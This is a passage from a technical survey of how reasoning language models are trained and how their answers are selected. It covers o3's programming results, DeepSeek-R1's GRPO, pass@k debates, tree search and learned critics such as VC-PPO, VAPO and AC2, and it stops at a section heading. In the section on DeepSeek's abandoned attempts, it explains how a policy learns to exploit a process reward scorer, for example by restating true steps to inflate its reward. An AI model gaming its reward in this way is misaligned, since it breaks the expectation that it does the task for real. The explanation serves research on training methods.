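2. Have the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. Keep 256 inputs that pass at least 75% of these checks.
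3. Run every sampled program on the 256 inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
4. Score each program with a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests in the problem statement.
5. Rank the clusters by the average score of their programs, with a penalty for each program already submitted from that cluster.
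6. Take the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submit the best program from the best cluster.

If o1-ioi had solved an easier subtask contained in a harder one, the software also discarded any program for the harder subtask whose outputs differed from the successful program's. OpenAI set the penalty weights by simulating earlier olympiads.

The table includes o3, which OpenAI tested on the same problems after the contest. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

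| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Clustering and scoring | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most test-time compute | 395.64 |

A perfect selector could have scored 362.14 from o1-ioi's samples within the 50-submission limit, since each problem has only a few subtasks and one good program for each would have been enough. Random choice scored about 206 points less, and the selection procedure recovered 57 of those points, or about 28%. As with the small Llama model in *Large Language Monkeys*, the system often generated a good answer and then failed to pick it.

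OpenAI's tests on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, give a rough idea of which parts of the procedure helped. Without any selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807. Discarding programs that failed the public example tests raised the rating by 285 points, to 2,092. Clustering, generated tests and the learned scoring function, which completed the procedure, together added another 122 points, for a rating of 2,214.

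### How o3 checked its own programs

For the IOI problems, OpenAI gave o3 the original problem statements without dividing them into subtasks. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most compute. This rule requires no clustering, generated tests or trained scorer. o3 still scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold and higher than o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions per problem.

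Part of OpenAI's explanation is that o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second one that solved the problem by brute force. Such a program is usually too slow for the contest but much easier to get right. o3 then ran both on small inputs and compared the results. In OpenAI's published example, the inputs are random strings of up to four letters.

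For example, the task might be to count the whole numbers from 1 to N that are divisible by 3 or by 5, where N may be in the trillions. A fast program might add the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, while a slow program would test each number in turn. The two agree for every N up to 14. At N = 15 the fast program gives 8 and the slow one gives 7, because the fast program counts 15 twice. This mismatch would give a model a definite error to investigate. The method has a weakness, though, because tests that stopped at 14 would have missed the error.

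OpenAI reports that such strategies emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing them for o3. Human competitive programmers use them too, so o3's pre-training data probably described them. Reinforcement learning would then have made them more common because they tended to lead to correct programs. The model can respond to a failed comparison without an internal estimate of its chance of success, since the mismatch appears as text in its context.

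These results show that a model can reach a gold-medal score on these problems without a hand-built search or selection pipeline, at least with about a thousand attempts per problem. It isn't possible to tell from them how much such a pipeline would still have helped o3, because OpenAI changed the model and the selection method at the same time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software repairs, OpenAI used no specialised selection strategy for any model, and o3 still beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points.

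### The trained scorer behind o3's Codeforces rating

OpenAI still selected among the model's answers to get o3's Codeforces rating of 2,724, which was about 500 points above o1-ioi's. OpenAI explains in an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that it ranked the answers with a learned scoring function. It sampled 1,162 answers per problem and allowed ten submissions.

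The results for individual problems show that the ranking worked well. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten random submissions would have had a 5% chance of including one. The ranking put a correct program first. On another problem, with 12 correct programs, eight submissions failed before one succeeded. o3 solved every problem for which at least 9 of its 1,162 programs were correct. Adding up OpenAI's figures for all 102 problems shows that ten random submissions per problem would have solved about 62, while the ranked submissions solved 73.

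This scorer is easy to miss in the public debate. McAleese cited a Codeforces rating of over 2,700 in the same thread in which he called o1 "just" a language model. Both statements can be true, because the rating measured the model and the scorer together. Lambert had wrongly assumed that the rating came from a majority vote, which is a reason to be careful with his similar assumption about the ARC-AGI results.

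The appendix also contains some of the clearest public evidence that o3's evaluations did not use tree search. OpenAI notes that the process is "perfectly parallel", so with enough hardware, choosing the best programs takes only slightly longer than generating the longest single chain of thought. That fits a system that completes all the samples independently and then ranks them, but not step-by-step beam search.

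OpenAI doesn't specify whether the scorer took only the finished program as input or the chain of thought as well. In either case it ranked finished candidates, as a verifier does in best-of-n. OpenAI continued to select among several attempts in later systems, including its "pro" modes and its entry in the 2025 ICPC, a university programming contest.

### What OpenAI left out about training

None of this shows whether OpenAI trained o1 or o3 with a value model. ARC Prize's actor-critic guess could be right about training even though its guess about search at inference looks wrong. When Lambert first wrote about o1, he noted that the most successful reinforcement learning on language models had used methods like PPO, which train a value model alongside the policy. But other methods don't use one, and OpenAI did not name o1's algorithm in its announcement or its programming paper.

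Search during training also remains possible. The researcher Davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, maintained that o1 performs no tree search or beam search at inference because training had distilled the results of such searches into the model. He saw no reason in principle why the same couldn't be true of o3. Brown's account of letting the model think for longer makes an elaborate search less likely, but it covers only how the abilities first appeared, not every stage of training.

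Outsiders have an even harder time establishing whether o1 or o3 internally estimates its chance of success. Testing for such an estimate requires access to a model's activations while it reasons. OpenAI hasn't released the weights of either model, so researchers have had to look for these estimates in models whose weights are public.

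## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning without a value model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on AIME, and described its training in detail. DeepSeek had tried process rewards and AlphaZero-style search but gave up on both, and the method it kept doesn't train a value model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, without first showing it worked solutions. Simple programs determined the rewards by comparing mathematical answers with the known ones, running code against tests and checking the format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 problems with 16 traces per problem. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 samples reached 86.7%. The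 traces grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, though it was not rewarded specifically for doing either.

R1 itself went through further training stages, mainly to make its reasoning readable and its answers more helpful. One late stage used learned reward models, but only to score finished responses to general requests such as writing.

### The group average in place of a critic

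DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of traces for each problem and gives trace i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the earlier group of eight traces with two correct, subtracting the mean gave +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. This scaling gives rare successes more weight. If only one trace in 16 is correct, its tokens get +3.87. Two further terms keep training stable by limiting how much a single update can change the probability of a trace and by penalising drift from a recent copy of the model.

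All the traces in a group are rollouts from the same prefix, the bare problem, so their average reward estimates that prefix's value. With 16 traces, the standard error is at most 0.125. GRPO thus uses a value estimate without training a network to predict value. It has no estimate for any later point in a trace, so all the tokens in a trace share one advantage. A group in which every trace succeeds or every trace fails provides no learning signal, because all its advantages are zero.

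PPO's value model predicts the result at every token. DeepSeek objected that this model is typically about as large as the policy, so training and storing it takes a lot of compute and memory. Predicting the result from a partial trace is also hard when the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics, using a smaller model. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the critic's predictions about later parts of the trace. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ at 1.0, where a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, PPO nearly caught up. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on its critic, although other teams later trained useful critics.

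### The two attempts DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek first tried process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, once a learned scorer supplies the reward, the policy learns to exploit it.

Suppose a scorer gives high marks to any true, clearly written step, and the reward is the sum of these marks. On the problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, a trace could then earn more by restating "there are 33 multiples of 3" in ten different ways than by finding the answer. Such a scorer might still be useful for ranking a few finished traces, because few of them would happen to exploit the flaw. Over thousands of updates, though, reinforcement learning tends to find such flaws and exploit them more and more.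 Retraining the scorer to keep up takes more compute and complicates the training. DeepSeek says process reward models are good at reranking answers and assisting guided search, but found that in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra compute.

The second attempt was Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, used a pre-trained value model to guide the search for answers, and then trained both the policy and the value model on the results. DeepSeek planned to repeat this cycle, as AlphaZero does.

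Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so DeepSeek capped the number of extensions at each node. The search could then get stuck among mediocre options. For instance, if only 5% of the model's continuations contain the key idea, a node limited to eight extensions misses it 66% of the time. The value model guided every step of the search, so its errors also directly lowered the quality of the results. DeepSeek found a fine-grained value model inherently difficult to train, and without a better one in each round, the cycle couldn't keep improving.

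DeepSeek concludes that tree search "can improve performance during inference when paired with a pre-trained value model", but that improving the model repeatedly through its own searches remains unsolved. This conclusion is narrower than people often make it, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't show that these approaches can't produce good reasoning models. Elsewhere it suggests that majority voting or tree search could complement R1's long reasoning, but it gives figures only for voting, which raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

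### Does training teach new reasoning or select old reasoning?

DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text already contained a great deal of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's explanation is that the base model could produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. Imitation of reasoning models is unlikely to fully explain the gains, though. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1, and the resulting model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

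Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the limits of this explanation using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k samples. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve the first in 10% of its samples and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 60% and never solves the second. Training would then have raised pass@1 from 6% to 30%, but with 256 samples the base model would almost always solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

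Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better at small k in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but base models overtook them at larger k. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's traces, although this check covered only two AIME problems.

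If they are right, reinforcement learning builds selection into the policy. The trained model is more likely to produce, on the first try, the kind of good trace that someone with a perfect checker could find by sampling the base model hundreds of times. The selection is far from complete. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. PPO, the one with a learned critic, did about as well as the rest.

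By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate traces from R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k tested.

#### Lucky answers and lost problems

A model that samples an AIME problem a thousand times may reach the correct whole-number answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a success only when a language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of samples up to 1,024, but showed no improvement on Minerva.

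They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's traces reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed half reach it 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.6, so before scaling, the sound traces receive +0.3 on average and the flawed ones −0.3. But a flawed trace that reaches the right answer still receives +0.4. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most easy questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

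Lucky answers probably explain only part of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved and found at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six they could judge. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it in 256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few solutions, which can stop it from solving other problems. During ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model began to solve some problems that it had failed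 in all 256 samples before training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would have provided no training signal from these groups, because subtracting the group's average reward leaves zero when every attempt fails. They instead gave every failed trace a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so the model learned only which traces to avoid. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The AIME has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three problems, and on two other difficult tests the method only about matched the base model. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach, since a model with a 0.1% chance of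 success per sample would fail all 256 times in 77% of cases.

#### Choosing between two known strategies

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what a base model has learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what the model had learned by inventing an arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers and teaching a small Qwen model to solve problems in it. In some problems, the model is given a starting number and must find the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end.

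The researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, using problems with two to five operations. They then applied GRPO with rewards only for correct answers. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

| Strategies taught | Before GRPO | After GRPO on short problems | After GRPO on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
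| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model taught both strategies initially chose between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to match the strategy to the problem. Training also made the strategies more reliable. The backward-only model, which had just one strategy to use, improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems suited to it. None of the models taught a single strategy developed the other one.

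This is the most direct evidence that outcome rewards can build selection into a policy. It also shows that the selection may need only a simple mechanism. The model behaves as if it had compared the values of two openings and chosen the better one, but it could have just learned which kind of answer to give to each kind of question.

#### New combinations of old steps

Training that only improves familiar steps can look as if it has created a new ability. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning paths in this way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found some support in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a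 target. Trained models handled more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions with structures they hadn't seen.

Other experiments found more limited gains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well but usually failed when a problem required two of them together, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that training helped models progress from short chains of subproblems to longer ones only if the models had already seen some chained examples. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what the base model can do.

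Both sides could be right about different problems. Selecting among whole traces is enough when the base model occasionally solves the problem. If it almost never does, training has to make individual steps more reliable or find successes that ordinary sampling misses.

### DeepSearch: tree search back in training

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, used tree search to look for those rare successes. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Because a single search on a very hard problem took about 18 minutes, they searched only on problems that the model usually failed and stored any correct solutions for reuse.

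DeepSearch has no value network. The model proposes several next steps, the search continues until some branches reach an answer, and a verifier checks those answers. The search passes the result, +1 or −1, back along one chosen path, giving later steps more weight. On a correct ten-step path, the third step gets +0.3 and the eighth gets +0.8. If every branch fails, the search passes back the result of the wrong path the model was most confident in. To decide where to continue, it compares unfinished branches across the whole tree and favours those that are deep or follow high-scoring steps.

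Training uses these scores to give each step its own advantage, which GRPO can't do. The scores aren't strictly values, because a step that has led to one correct answer keeps a positive score even if most other continuations from it fail.

The table shows each model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the additional compute beyond the starting model. None of the models used tree search at test time.

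| Training | Extra steps | Extra GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| More ordinary training | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| More ordinary training | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

DeepSearch did better than the longest ordinary run while using less than a fifth as much extra compute. But it improved on the starting model by only 1.25 points, and that model had already taken about 24,000 GPU hours to train.

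A plain version of tree search lowered accuracy to 60.27%. Changing how results passed back through the tree raised it to 61.38%, and giving each step its own score instead of the final result raised it to 61.85%. The rest of the gain came from adjusting how training scaled the advantages and from comparing branches across the whole tree. Wu and colleagues had no value model to train, so they avoided DeepSeek's hardest problem. But they ran only 50 steps on a small model, so it's unclear whether the cycle would keep improving at the scale where DeepSeek gave up.

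## Value models in the training of reasoning models, from VC-PPO to AC2

DeepSeek trained R1 without a critic, and much of the field followed. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues call this shift largely pragmatic. They attribute it to critics' computational demands and unreliability, the same reasons DeepSeek gave, and propose using much smaller critics instead. Others suspected that critics had failed because of how people trained them, and from early 2025 they began to find methods that worked on long chains of thought. By September 2026, one group was using a critic's predictions in place of the final reward in many of its training updates.

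### Training a critic beside the policy

The standard method with a critic is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The critic usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the output layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. The two networks then train together in rounds:

1. The policy writes a batch of traces, and a verifier scores them.
2. The critic predicts the value at every token.
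3. The training program combines the scores and predictions into an advantage for each token.
4. The policy trains on these advantages, within a limit on how far one update can go.
5. The critic update moves each prediction towards a target, which in the simplest case is the trace's final reward.

The third step uses generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced for continuous control tasks such as moving simulated robots. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each step:

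δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

After the last step, the real reward takes the place of V(s_{t+1}). The advantage of a step is its own change plus a fading share of the later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose the weak model is again counting the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It notes that six numbers are divisible by both, then correctly counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but miscalculates 33 + 20 − 6 as 46 and gets a reward of 0. The table shows the advantage of each step at three settings of λ.

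| Step | Critic's prediction | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the overlap | 0.20 → 0.60 | −0.20 | +0.325 | +0.40 |
| Counts the multiples | 0.60 → 0.90 | −0.60 | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| Makes the arithmetic error | 0.90 → 0 (real reward) | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t), so the critic supplies only a baseline. Both good steps get negative advantages here because the trace failed, but averaging over many traces corrects this. If 60% of the traces that open by noting the overlap succeed, that opening gets an advantage of +0.80 in the successful traces and −0.20 in the failed ones, for an average of +0.40.

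At λ = 0 the advantage is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). The opening gets its +0.40 whatever happens later, provided the critic is right. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.10 after the opening, this useful step would get −0.10 in every trace, and more sampling wouldn't correct it. At λ = 1 the same mistake would leave the opening's advantage unchanged. It would shift the advantages of all possible second steps equally, which adds noise but doesn't favour one step over another.

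Lowering λ therefore reduces noise but lets more of the critic's errors into the policy. It also affects how much text the policy has to generate. As Wen and colleagues point out, any λ above 0 requires the final reward, so every trace has to run to its end, while at λ = 0 the policy can stop anywhere.

### Why PPO collapsed on long traces

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance applied ordinary PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell almost from the start, and the chains of thought became much shorter. The verifier checked only the answer, so it did not reward shorter chains. The team traced the problem to two practices that developers had carried over from training chatbots.

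The first problem was that the critic started from a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished responses, and they tend to give unfinished text a low score simply because it is unfinished. A critic that starts from one therefore predicts higher values as the trace nears its end, whether or not the reasoning has improved. Each increase produces a positive δ. The resulting bias was largest for early tokens, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the shrinking traces to it.

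The second habit was to set λ to 0.95. GAE multiplies the final reward by λ once for every token between it and the token being graded, so the reward's weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places from the end and practically zero for a token 1,000 places from the end. PPO normally uses the same λ to compute the critic's training targets. The targets for early tokens therefore came almost entirely from the critic's own later predictions, which gave a critic that started out wrong little chance to learn from real results.

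Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, addresses each problem separately:

- **Value pre-training** freezes the policy, samples many responses from it and trains the critic to predict their real outcomes before the main training begins. The critic's error first drops quickly, as its predictions move into the right range. It then falls more slowly, which the team interprets as the critic learning which tokens help.
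- **Separate λ settings** give the critic λ = 1, so that every prefix has the real outcome as its target, while the policy keeps a lower λ to reduce noise.

With traces of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. The score also depended on how long the critic was pre-trained. After 100 steps of the main training, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The longest pre-training run may have led to a lower score than the 100-step run because it overfitted.

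Once the critic had its own λ, the policy did best with a λ slightly below 1. It scored 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1. DeepSeek, by contrast, had found that PPO did much better at 1 than at 0.95. If DeepSeek used one λ for both networks, the lower setting would also have kept its critic from learning from real outcomes, which could explain the difference.

With twice the length limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. The lead was specific to competition mathematics, which made up most of the training data. VC-PPO scored 0.6 points lower than GRPO on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.2 points higher on Codeforces problems.

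### VAPO against methods without a critic

A month later, ByteDance combined these remedies with several others. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the trace:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives a λ of 0.99 for a trace of 2,000 tokens and 0.999 for one of 20,000. The GAE weights sum to roughly 1/(1 − λ), so the policy's effective horizon is a twentieth of the trace, whatever its length. With a fixed λ of 0.95, the horizon is about 20 tokens, often less than a sentence.

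The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. All the models started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DAPO is a refined critic-free method.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as run by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without value pre-training | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
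| VAPO | 60 |

VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many training steps, and its peak scores in three runs were all between 60 and 61. Removing value pre-training brought back the collapse in trace length. These results are good evidence that a badly prepared critic can ruin training and that a well-prepared one can be part of a strong method.

The 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for the critic itself. VAPO also trained the policy to imitate its own correct traces, which added about 6 points and doesn't require a critic. Results for critic-free training also vary. GRPO scored 38.9% in Yuan and colleagues' comparison and 47% in DeepSeek's, with the same base model but different training data.

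### How accurate the critics were

A good AIME score doesn't show that the critic's predictions were right. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critics directly in 2024 by comparing their predictions with the results of many rollouts from the same prefixes. The critics' estimates of the chance of success were often wrong, and the critics were barely better than random choice at ranking alternative next steps.

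The team's alternative, VinePPO, keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the critic with averages over rollouts. The change in this average across a reasoning step becomes the advantage of every token in that step. The policy doesn't train directly on these rollouts, which are used only to measure value.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. They tuned PPO extensively and gave VinePPO the same settings. Each VinePPO round usually took longer because of the extra sampling, but VinePPO reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the total time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so it seemed to learn more general lessons from each problem. Since PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, the experiment shows that better estimates can improve training.

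These models wrote short solutions, however, and rollouts cost far more on the long traces of reasoning models.

*Hista and Numca* later reported that the critics of standard methods such as PPO degenerate towards a coarse group average. Such a critic can distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but it adds little to the estimate GRPO gets by averaging the rewards for a group of responses.

### Critics that reason before they score

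Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that the usual critic has too little computation because it must estimate a value from the problem and a partial solution in a single pass through the network. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions require more sequential computation than a single pass of fixed depth can perform, however large the network. This worst-case argument doesn't prove that estimating the value of an ordinary mathematics trace requires that much computation.

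Shan and colleagues tested the idea by training critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied a lot between seeds.

GenAC uses a language model as the critic, which writes a short analysis of the partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. These critics were more accurate at every size, and larger ones did better. In one example, the critic's score fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution.

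The critic first learns to imitate analyses written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (r − v)²

where r is the policy's real reward and v is the critic's prediction. This formula favours honest probabilities. If 60% of continuations succeed, predicting 0.6 earns an average of 0.76, while predicting 1 earns only 0.60.

GPT-5 was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129 compared with 0.051 for a trained critic based on an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics, but it had no information about what this particular policy could do. Shan and colleagues therefore include the policy's size and recent average success rate in their prompt. Including these lowered the error in every version they tested.

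The table shows how often each kind of critic picked the best of several possible next segments, judged by rollouts.

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | GenAC's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Even the better critic failed to identify the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time, although some of the others may have been nearly as good.

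GenAC's much more accurate critic improved the policy only slightly. Averaged over six mathematics tests, GenAC reached 51.90%, VC-PPO 50.39% and GRPO 50.22%. Most of GenAC's lead came from two of the tests, and GRPO scored higher than GenAC on the 2025 AIME. GenAC's lead was still growing when training ended, but it needed about 2.1 times as much compute per round as PPO.

### V0: predicting success from a track record

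An ordinary critic needs retraining whenever the policy changes. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving its model a record of 256 problems the policy recently attempted, each marked as solved or failed. From this record and the text of a new problem, the model predicts the policy's chance of success without updating its own parameters.

V0 first converts each problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A trained adapter condenses this into a small set of features, and TabPFN, a model built for predictions from small tables, compares the new problem with the record. If a policy solves 70% of its problems, V0 could lower its training error by predicting about 0.7 every time. To prevent this, V0 is also trained to rank pairs of problems under the same record, where the policy's overall strength doesn't help.

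On problems absent from its training data, V0 gave a solved problem a higher score than a failed one about 70% of the time for each of three policies. An ordinary critic did so 51% to 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A training program can use V0 to decide how many attempts each problem deserves. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose traces all succeed or all fail, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the useful signal from B attempts at a problem with success chance p as

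B(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)^(B−1)]

With eight attempts, this comes to 5.1 for a problem the policy solves 20% of the time, 4.0 at 50% and 0.4 at 95%. Moving attempts to the more useful problems improved results on an olympiad test by about 2% over a similar allocation method without V0. The same predictions can be used to route a user's question to the cheapest model that is likely to answer it.

"State zero" in the full title means the problem before any reasoning. V0 can replace GRPO's group average, but it can't yet score a partial trace, so it can't be used to identify which steps helped.

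### Giving the critic information the policy lacks

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, August 2026) tested critics with access to information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the policy's other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so the extra information can't bias the policy's training, provided that it doesn't depend on what the policy writes next in the trace being graded. A better-informed baseline also reduces noise.

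With a 4-billion-parameter policy, these critics led to higher training rewards than ordinary critics in all four experiments. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic had the completed grid. A critic without it would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid.

The team's other method, TETHER, uses a baseline that is a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the average reward of the policy's other attempts. For example, if the critic predicts 0.60 with a weight of 0.4, and the other attempts average 0.25, the baseline is 0.39. The critic's weight starts at zero, and the training program adjusts it according to how well the critic has predicted recent rewards. TETHER did better than the critic alone on all four tasks tested. It did better than the group average on two, tied on one and did worse on Sudoku.

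Venkatraman and colleagues also found that lowering λ only slightly, from 1 to 0.999888, clearly improved results on traces of up to 8,192 tokens. At that setting, the first token of the longest traces still receives 40% of the final reward signal, while at 0.95 it receives essentially none. Studies that compared only 0.95 and 1, as DeepSeek's did, could easily have missed the useful range. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of traces rather than total compute, so the higher rewards don't show that the critics were worth the extra compute.

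*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) computes the baseline from the policy's own activations, without a separate critic.

### AC2: updating the policy before the trace ends

All these methods that score traces still require the policy to finish each trace. AC2 (Actor-Critic with Action Chunking), by Wen and colleagues, removes that requirement for problems on which the critic has proved accurate. The policy writes a chunk of 10,000 tokens, the critic scores the result, and the policy learns from that score.

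The critic and the policy are the same network. To get a value, the training program interrupts the policy during an attempt and adds a prompt to predict how much credit the attempt will earn if it continues within its remaining token budget. The network outputs a number from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, without reasoning first. AC2 therefore explicitly trains a model to estimate its own chances of success. The training program uses these estimates, but the experiments don't test whether the model also uses them while it reasons.

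#### The training loop

AC2 keeps a store of 256 recent complete traces, both good and bad, and adds new ones in every round. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take 192 stored traces and cut each at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens, possibly at the very beginning.
2. Sample 16 continuations from each cut. If the problem isn't "ready", run them to the end and have a language model grade the proofs. If it is ready, stop each one after 10,000 new tokens and ask the critic for a value. A continuation that finishes earlier gets a real grade.
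3. Subtract the group's average from each continuation's value or grade to get its advantage, and update the policy on the new tokens.
4. Train the critic to predict the group's average from the text before the cut.

For example, if four continuations are scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.4 and the advantages are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.4. The critic then learns to predict 0.4 at the cut.

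A problem becomes ready when the critic's average error over the last five steps is below 0.20, its latest error on that problem is below 0.18, and the policy has produced at least one correct proof of it. Readiness works as a switch from λ = 1 to λ = 0 for each problem. The program still runs a quarter of the ready problems to the end, to check the critic and give it real outcomes to learn from. About 70% of sampled problems were ready by step 200.

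The correct proof also becomes a reference solution in the critic's prompt. The critic's error was lower with the reference at all four points tested during training. The safeguard in *Le Critique* doesn't fully apply here, because it assumes λ = 1. At λ = 0, a critic that misuses the reference passes its errors directly to the policy.

#### Results on olympiad proofs

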